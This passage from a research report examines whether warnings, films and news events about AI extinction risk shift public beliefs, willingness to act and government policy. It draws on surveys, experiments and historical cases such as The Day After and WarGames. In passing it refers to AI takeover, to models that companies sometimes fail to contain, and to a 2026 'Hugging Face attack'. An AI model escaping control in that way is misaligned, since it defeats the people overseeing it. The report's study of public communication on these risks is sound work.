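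The audience was also far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Another 40 people completed only the first questionnaire, and they would include anyone who left early in irritation. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who had just listened to an author for an hour may have felt some pressure to agree with him, although their answers were anonymous. The researchers had no comparison group and did not contact anyone later, and Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk.

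Confidence rose along with the estimates, especially among newcomers. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people genuinely updated their beliefs, with "a sense of greater clarity". But a good speaker can make an audience more confident in a claim without making them better at explaining it.

It is also hard to count the higher estimates as a gain in understanding, because nobody knows the right answer. Kestin and Soares adapted their question from a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, in which AI researchers gave a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The Observatory's participants answered a slightly different question, and their estimates rose from a little below the researchers' mean to a little above it, which took them further above the median. The Harvard audience started far above both figures, though it was considering a world in which nobody restrained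 the companies.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides better evidence that warnings change beliefs, because it reports experiments that assigned people to groups at random. The three online experiments, run in 2024, included 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. People who read about the threat to humanity rated AI's ability to cause a catastrophe higher than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

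That is 6 or 7 per cent of the scale's width, only slightly more than the rise in concern among the Norwich filmgoers. It is still a notable effect for a few headlines that take a minute to read.

### Believing a warning and acting on it

Campaigners who want new laws need people to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested in October 2025 which messages Americans thought would make them act. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, and the others work for a campaign agency and a think tank.

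Researchers wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each of the 1,063 respondents answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and respondents picked the most and least compelling. The researchers combined these choices into a score for each message. This method prevents people from giving everything high marks, as they often do when they rate messages one at a time.

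Jobs was the highest-scoring theme and children also did very well, while existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups of respondents. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, but still came fourth of six.

The scores rank the messages but don't measure how far apart they are in practice. Existential risk could come last and still persuade thousands of people to sign a petition, or jobs could come first and persuade few. The respondents also reported only what they thought would move them, and nobody checked whether they acted. Each theme had just three messages, so one weak message could sharply lower its average, as happened to mental health with a message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality. Better-written messages might likewise have raised the score for existential risk, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that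 the theme mattered more than how they presented it.

These results do not contradict the studies in which warnings raised estimates. Suppose a woman watches one of the Observatory's videos and raises her estimate of the chance of human extinction from 10 to 20 per cent, which counts as success by the Observatory's measure. She may still say that the message about jobs is the one that would make her write to her senator, because her employer is already replacing people with software. She may also think a letter could help protect her job but could hardly prevent extinction.

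Trippenbach and colleagues offer psychological explanations for the gap. People confronted with their own death tend to defend themselves by avoiding or rejecting the message. They underestimate exponential growth, as the forum contributor who wanted an AI blockbuster also complained. They also more easily remember and engage with things that relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The researchers admit that they borrowed these ideas from other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that the ideas apply to AI.

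Nuclear war doesn't fit the first explanation well. It reminds people of death at least as forcefully as AI does, yet Trippenbach and colleagues count *The Day After* as a film that did mobilise people. They explain the exception by noting that many viewers in 1983 remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If that is right, familiarity matters more than fear of death, and a real accident might help AI campaigners more than a better-written warning.

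Google searches give some support to this. Worldwide searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but they remained very low compared with searches for other subjects. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the news about Raine raised public interest in regulation in a way that years of warnings about extinction had not. The comparison is suggestive, but many more people were using chatbots by 2025 and might have searched for regulation for other reasons.

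Even job loss, the winning theme, does not lead directly to political action. People in the researchers' focus groups cared deeply about losing their jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility. Campaigners would have to persuade them that government was responsible too.

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with concerns about jobs and children, then using the resulting pressure to win broader rules that would also cover dangerous models, such as safety tests before release and independent audits. They concede that politicians might stop at a shallow measure, such as an age limit for chatbots. Like the Center for Humane Technology's campaign, their plan doesn't require supporters to understand how AI might escape control.

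### Does talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

Critics such as Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru fear that warnings about extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments mainly to test whether reading about extinction-level dangers reduces concern about present ones, including bias, misinformation and job losses. They asked people to rate both kinds of danger.

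Researchers found no consistent sign that headlines about existential risk from AI reduce people's concern about its present harms. In the first experiment, the headlines made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms too. In the second, people who read them thought present harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This result fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers adjusted for multiple comparisons, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. Every group in that experiment thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

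In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks did not "automatically" reduce attention to present problems. On social media, Hoes called the long-term risks "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on a forum popular with AI safety researchers, expressed annoyance at the phrase but accepted the finding. Its writer thought the phrase showed that any bias Hoes had was against concern about existential risk, which would make the result more believable.

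The experiments address only part of the critics' objection. A survey respondent can give high scores to both extinction and bias, but newspapers have limited front-page space and parliamentary committees have limited sessions. Discussion of existential risk could therefore displace other harms from the news or from politics without changing how anyone rates them. Bender and Gebru also worry that executives use talk of superintelligence to avoid regulation, and no experiment on readers could rule that out.

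People who hear about extinction can apparently go on worrying about deepfakes, so campaigners have one less reason to hesitate before tying a warning to a film or news story. The result doesn't show how people respond to months of coverage rather than five headlines.

### Machines that sound human

Films usually give an AI a voice and a motive, and ordinary writing can do something similar. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out that even the verb "says" in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" can encourage readers to see the program as a speaker with intentions. If such language strongly affected opinion, campaigners would have to worry about every headline in which an AI "wants" or "decides" something.

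Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this with 815 Americans between January and May 2026. Most of them read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either language models or the systems that recommend products and films. Some read human-like wording, such as that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading.

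The wording had little effect. The researchers compared the two versions on 13 measures, including who is to blame when AI causes harm and whether people risk losing control of it. The evidence favoured no difference on 12 of these and was inconclusive on the other.

The researchers also gave 97 people excerpts from articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's future power with that of nuclear weapons. Afterward, these readers had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make AI safe. The researchers measured the evidence for each change with a Bayes factor, which compares how likely the results would be if opinions had changed with how likely they would be if opinions had not. It was about 147,000 to 1 for AI's effect on society and about 37 to 1 for safety testing.

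The result for safety testing may be less reliable than it appears. To avoid repetition, the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, so some of the change could come from the difference in questions. Readers of the neutral articles answered the same two sets and could have served as a comparison group, but the researchers report the before-and-after change only for people who read the warning. The result for AI's effect on society is more reliable, because everyone answered the same question twice.

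They could not tell whether the warning changed views on loss of control, the measure closest to existential risk. The questions on loss of control also differed before and after the warning, which may have hidden a real change. Or readers may have become gloomier about AI in general without accepting that it could escape control, much as the Norwich filmgoers became more worried about radioactive waste after a film about the climate.

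Hou and colleagues conclude that people may be more sensitive to a text's argument than to whether it makes AI sound human. A campaigner writing about a film should probably spend more effort on correcting its plot than on removing every humanizing verb. But the participants read the articles on a web page in a single sitting, and nobody has tested whether the excited voices in Netflix's documentary about the Hugging Face attack give viewers a different idea of the models than a plain transcript would.

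### What nobody has tested

None of these studies measured whether people understood existential risk better after a warning. The researchers asked for opinions, estimates, ratings and choices between messages. Someone who thought machines would rebel out of hatred could have given the same answers as someone who understood instrumental convergence.

Hou and colleagues came closest, because they gave participants a short comprehension test after each article. They used it only to exclude careless readers, meaning those who answered fewer than seven of the nine questions correctly. Three of the 100 people who read the warning failed. This suggests that most people can follow an article about catastrophic risk when someone pays them to read it carefully. But participants took the test immediately after reading, and the researchers did not test whether they could explain the danger in their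 own words.

No one compared the same warning with and without a media event. Carpenter and Young's film reminder was only a list of titles, and the people who saw it did not then read a warning. Trippenbach and colleagues happened to test their messages a few days before *A House of Dynamite*, a thriller about a nuclear missile, came to Netflix. Repeating the test a week later could have shown whether the messages about weapons of mass destruction did better once people had watched the film.

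All the surveys also predate July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. People who followed that news may find warnings more believable than the Observatory's participants did in 2023, or they may have heard so many warnings that one more has no effect.

*Artificial* would be a good film for the missing experiment. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch its trailer, read a short article about loss of control, do both, or do neither. They would then ask everyone whether a machine must be malicious to be dangerous, and whether replacing the head of OpenAI would remove the risk. If the group given both answered less accurately than people who only read the article, the trailer would have interfered with the explanation. If that group answered more accurately than people who only watched the trailer, the article would have corrected at least some of what the trailer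 suggested.

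## How long the effects last and whether they reach governments

Most researchers who tested AI warnings questioned people within minutes or hours of the warning. Laws take months or years to pass, so campaigners also need to know whether public interest lasts that long, and whether a government might act before it fades.

### The issue-attention cycle

Public interest in a problem often rises suddenly and then fades, whether or not anyone solves the problem. The economist Anthony Downs called this pattern the issue-attention cycle. In *Up and down with ecology* (Downs, 1972), he divided it into five stages:

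1. The problem exists and may already alarm some experts, but the public takes little notice.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public. People also become enthusiastic, because they believe society can solve the problem quickly.
3. People gradually learn how much a solution would cost, and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit millions of them. Downs gave the example of traffic and smog, which persist because drivers value their cars.
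4. Interest declines. Some people lose heart, some find the problem threatening and stop thinking about it, and some get bored. By then another problem is usually reaching its second stage and draws attention away.
5. The problem stays in the background, with occasional revivals of interest.

Someone who wants the problem solved is better off in the last stage than in the first, because governments may have set up agencies and programmes by then. Downs thought these almost always survived the loss of interest. He mentioned the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the American government created for its War on Poverty. The office closed a few years after he wrote, but Head Start, a preschool programme it launched, outlived it by decades. An event that holds attention for a month can therefore matter for much longer if campaigners win a new law or agency in that month.

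Downs thought only some problems went through the cycle. These usually harmed a minority, often less than 15 per cent of the population, came from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful few, and were not exciting enough to stay in the news. Existential risk from AI meets the first two conditions, since nobody has yet lived through an AI takeover, and both AI companies and their customers benefit from better models. It may not meet the third, because companies release new models every few months and sometimes fail to contain them, which gives journalists new reasons to write about AI. Critics of Downs have objected that he overlooked how one issue can raise or lower attention to another. Worries about jobs, for example, might keep existential risk in the news or replace it.

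### Concern about AI since 2021

Pew, an American polling organisation, has asked every year since 2021 how people feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. They can say they are more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives these figures for the share who were more concerned:

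| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Concern among adults as a whole rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023 and has hardly changed since. This pattern matches neither the rise and fall of one of Downs's cycles nor a steady climb.

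Although the average is flat, concern among people aged 50 to 64 has fallen by 12 points since 2023, which may be the kind of fading that Downs described. Among adults under 30, it has risen by 13 points, and most of them now say they are more concerned than excited.

Growing use of AI doesn't seem to explain the national trend in worry, because worry stopped rising while use continued to grow. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), about half of adults said they used chatbots, and about a quarter used them every day. The share who use ChatGPT has more than doubled since 2023, although Pew changed the wording of that question during that time. Use might still explain the trend among young adults, most of whom use chatbots, but so might fear for their jobs. Of adults under 30, 73 per cent now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61 per cent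 in 2024.

Downs was writing about attention, however, and Pew's question measures concern. Someone can remain uneasy about AI for years while rarely thinking about it. Pew's question also doesn't mention extinction, so a person who dislikes automated customer service and a person who fears an AI takeover may give the same answer. Google searches are a better measure of attention, and searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023.

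### Why a poll series cannot credit one campaign

Pew's series cannot show how much of the 14-point jump of 2022–23 came from campaigning and how much from other events, because it has no figures between the two surveys. In those months, the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter and the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement. Millions of people also tried ChatGPT, which had come out only two weeks before Pew's December survey. OpenAI released GPT-4, Geoffrey Hinton left Google, and *Oppenheimer* reached cinemas.

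A poll can also fail to detect the effect of a campaign that worked, as may have happened with *The Day After Tomorrow*. *The AI Doc* sold a little over 100,000 cinema tickets, or about one for every 2,600 American adults. If every ticket had made one unconcerned adult concerned, the national share of concerned adults would have risen by about 0.04 percentage points. Pew's figure rose by 2 points between 2025 and 2026, but that could easily be chance.

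More frequent polls would help measure these effects. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warned that results depend heavily on a survey's wording, sample and timing, and listed the lack of high-quality tracking studies as one of the main research gaps. Pew finished its latest interviews on 28 June 2026, about three weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so that survey can't show whether the summer's incidents worried people.

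### Reaching an official instead of the public

A campaign could succeed without changing any of these figures. A president or committee chair can start a policy alone, so a film that impresses one such person may do more than one that slightly worries a million voters. A film can also help officials who have wanted a policy for years by prompting their superiors to ask about the subject.

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that governments act when three conditions coincide: officials regard something as a problem, somebody has a workable proposal ready, and the political mood favours action. He called the short period when this happens a policy window. Advocates who have spent years preparing a proposal can use the window to get it adopted, but those who start writing one only when it opens may not finish before it closes.

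Films and news stories mostly help with the first condition. They can make a problem vivid, but they seldom supply a draft law or change who holds power. In MEL Magazine's *How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*, David Kirby, who studies how scientists advise film-makers, said that the asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* reduced the "giggle factor" that had kept people from taking the danger seriously, and even led to public hearings. If so, they had the opposite effect to the one Kelsey Piper fears from the *Terminator* films. But officials already had a real example of the danger, because astronomers had watched a comet strike Jupiter in 1994, four years before the films came out.

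A film's influence on a government is easy to exaggerate, because film-makers like to hear that they changed history and officials like a good anecdote. Three American cases are documented well enough to test such stories.

### *The Day After*

Peace groups started preparing for *The Day After* months before ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983. The film shows a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri and the slow deaths of many survivors. The groups wanted a freeze, an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to stop building nuclear weapons. Janet Michaud of the Committee against Nuclear War said, "ABC is doing a $7 million advertising job for our issue."

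*Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) describes the organisers' campaign using their letters and leaflets. They obtained advance copies of the film, so they knew what viewers would see. They sent local activists viewing-party kits with discussion questions, and a manual for giving interviews. They preferred to advertise local telephone numbers as well as a national one, so that worried viewers would reach a neighbour who could recruit them. Physicians for Social Responsibility alone had members on more than 150 television programmes and 100 radio programmes around the time of the broadcast. In Lawrence, Kansas, which is destroyed in the film, more than 500 people held a candlelight vigil.

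This was piggybacking on a scale that no AI group has matched, but the organisers still depended on the network. ABC refused to let one new group advertise its telephone number during the film or for 48 hours afterwards.

Support for a nuclear freeze did not change after the broadcast, according to a George Washington University poll. As many as eight in ten Americans had already supported one in 1982, so few were left to persuade. *Time* reported another poll in which more people backed President Reagan's nuclear policies after the film than before, and fewer thought a nuclear war was likely. Americans' expectation of a nuclear war had already peaked in 1982, before the broadcast, according to Powell's University of Chicago master's thesis.

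Pollsters may have asked the wrong questions. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, disputed the impression the polls had given. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, asking how much people thought about nuclear war and whether they believed their own political actions could help prevent it. Someone who already supported a nuclear freeze could change on both points without changing their answer to a pollster.

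There is little sign that viewers talked about the film for long. Six months later, the *New York Times* reported on high school students in the New York and Chicago areas. One said the film had probably helped make nuclear weapons a major factor in how they would vote. Another said his friends had talked about it for a few days and then tired of it.

The claim that the film changed history rests mainly on its effect on Reagan, who watched a tape of it at Camp David on 10 October. He wrote in his *Diary Entry* (Reagan, 1983) that the film left him depressed and that he supported a deterrent, but also that he could not say whether the film would help the "anti nukes".

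In his *Diary Entry* for 18 November (Reagan, 1983), Reagan dismissed the film as "'anti-nuke' propaganda" but wrote that "we're going to take it over" and present it as a reason to continue his policies. Secretary of State George Shultz made that case on ABC immediately after the film, so viewers heard the government's interpretation before most of them could discuss the film with a peace group. If *Time*'s poll was right, the tactic may have worked. Campaigners who attach a warning to an event should expect their opponents to use the event too.

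Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". In January 1984 Reagan did give a much more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union. But the film is only one of the causes Craig cites, and Reagan's diary suggests what some of the others might be. On the day he made plans to take over the broadcast, Reagan also had "a most sobering experience", a briefing on the American plan for nuclear war. He and Shultz discussed setting up new channels to the Soviets, whom he thought so "paranoid about being attacked" that someone should reassure them. Earlier that month, the Soviet military had nearly mistaken a NATO exercise for the start of a nuclear attack.

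Overpeck found no immediate effect on Reagan's foreign policy. Reagan still sent new missiles to Europe, and nuclear arms talks did not resume for more than a year. In his memoirs, Reagan linked the film to his conviction that nobody could win a nuclear war. But he sought to prevent one partly by speeding up research into missile defense, which peace groups had not asked for.

In Kingdon's terms, the peace groups had a problem that everyone recognised and a proposal ready, but the president opposed the proposal. Although the film depressed him, that was not enough to open a policy window.

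### *WarGames*

The case that *WarGames* changed policy is stronger. In the film, a teenager hacks into the computer of the command that defends North America from air and missile attack, and nearly starts a world war. It opened on 3 June 1983, and Reagan watched it at Camp David the next night. Lawrence Lasker, one of its writers, told MEL Magazine that he had arranged the screening through Nancy Reagan, who had been a regular guest at his parents' dinner parties.

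Kaplan (2016), in *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, used interviews with participants and documents from the Reagan Library to trace what followed. On 8 June 1983, at a meeting about arms talks, Reagan described the plot of *WarGames* in detail to his advisers and 16 members of Congress, and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether anything like it could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him, "the problem is much worse than you think." Fifteen months of studies and memos led to a directive on the security of the nation's computers, which Reagan signed on 17 September 1984.

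Vessey could answer so quickly because a few experts had been worrying about the problem for years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, had warned in 1967 that people could break into networked computers. He also advised the writers of *WarGames* and assured them that their plot was plausible. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who supplied Vessey's answer and became the directive's main author, was a longtime friend of Ware's. The film prompted the president's question, and the officials he asked already agreed with Ware.

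The government was also revising its rules on communications security that summer. A working group assigned to rewrite a 1977 directive on telecommunications first met on 29 August, according to a CIA note of 7 September 1983 attached to an early draft of the new directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had prepared a draft that also covered computers. The CIA official who wrote the note warned that this significantly changed the directive's scope and that the NSA's new role was controversial.

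The note does not mention *WarGames*, but that proves little, because an official worried about the NSA's powers had no reason to bring up a film. The group first met about 11 weeks after Vessey's answer, which fits Kaplan's account. But the signed directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), opens with a different reason for covering computers, namely that new technology was erasing the distinction between them and telecommunications. Anyone updating the 1977 rules would probably have had to include computers eventually. The film's most likely effect was to make this happen sooner and with the president's interest behind it.

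Congress had also started work on computer crime before *WarGames* came out in 1983. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) records a hearing on a computer crime bill in September 1982. According to *Attacks on computers*, a summary from Los Alamos National Laboratory, in 1983 House members introduced six bills on computer crime and committees held hearings on real hackers, including the 414s, a group of young people from Milwaukee. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that committees also watched clips from *WarGames* and that someone described it as a realistic picture of the threat. By the time Congress passed its first federal law against hacking in 1984, members had the 414s as a real example as well as the film's vivid one.

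Several people who tell this story gain from it. Lasker co-wrote the film, and Kaplan's article appeared days before his book on the history of cyberwar. Kaplan's account is still much stronger than a screenwriter's recollection because it draws on documents and interviews. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched the film with the Reagans, told MEL Magazine that films did not change the president's policies. But Weinberg was talking about nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union, not computer security, and he agreed that *WarGames* had stayed on Reagan's mind. A loyal aide also has reason to deny that Hollywood influenced a president who had been an actor.

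The directive did not last in its original form. It had put the NSA in charge of protecting business and personal computers as well as the government's. Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas, objected to giving a spy agency that role at home, and Congress passed his bill to override the directive. The film had helped create an opportunity for new policy, but officials used that opportunity for a proposal the public had not debated.

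### *Mission: Impossible* and the order of 2023

Press claims about a film's influence on President Biden became stronger within two days. On 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed an executive order on AI, the Associated Press reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David with Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff. The film's villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine. Reed said that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about" (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry*). By 1 November, Fortune (2023) reported that the film had "helped inspire" the order.

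Reed's remark doesn't support that. Biden discussed AI with civil society groups in San Francisco in June, before the film opened in cinemas on 12 July. Also in July, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and the order built on them. Biden's Cabinet and his science advisers each discussed AI at two meetings before he signed the order.

The order's contents also point to other influences. It required the Commerce Department to write guidance on labelling AI-generated content, which Boak and O'Brien trace to Biden's alarm at seeing fake pictures of himself and his dog and learning that a program could copy a voice from a three-second recording. The order also required leading developers to share safety test results with the government. That rule would be useful against something like the Entity, but the companies had already promised to build in safety measures.

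Reed had an interest in getting the order noticed. Three months after the order was issued, he was convening the council of senior officials who reported on its progress, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024). An anecdote about a Tom Cruise film was more likely to make headlines than a list of deadlines for federal agencies. The clearest case of piggybacking here is therefore the White House's own, since an official used a film to publicise a finished policy.

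President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. He could do this alone, whereas repealing a law takes a vote of Congress. Some of the order's effects lasted longer. The Commerce Department had set up an AI Safety Institute to help carry it out, and in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name suggests different priorities, but the government kept a body that could test AI models, much as Downs would have predicted.

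### When lawmakers cite an AI incident

A real incident can reach a legislature quickly, especially when it has a named victim. In late August 2025, newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in ChatGPT. On 16 September, his father testified at a Senate hearing on the harm from chatbots. In October, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would bar companies from offering AI companions to children.

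California acted faster because its legislature already had a bill on companion chatbots, which Senator Steve Padilla had introduced months before the news about Raine. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, which requires companies to have a procedure for responding when a user talks about suicide, on 13 October. This is close to Kingdon's description of a policy window, with a sudden example of a problem, a finished proposal and politicians who wanted to be seen to act. But other families had made similar complaints before Raine's parents did, and the bill might have passed without the publicity about him.

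Existential risk is harder to bring before a committee, because nobody can testify about having suffered it. Even so, on 29 September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced AI to submit their systems to government tests, including tests for loss of control. MIRI's leaders had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* 13 days earlier. The book probably didn't prompt the bill, because the two senators had been working together on AI rules since 2023 and a bill normally takes longer than 13 days to write.

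A mention in a hearing is weak evidence of influence, because politicians look for vivid examples to support bills they already favour, as those who showed clips from *WarGames* may have done. A new sponsor or a changed clause soon after an event would be better evidence, particularly if letters or drafts showed who had asked for it. Researchers could look for such changes in the AI bills that were before Congress when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026.
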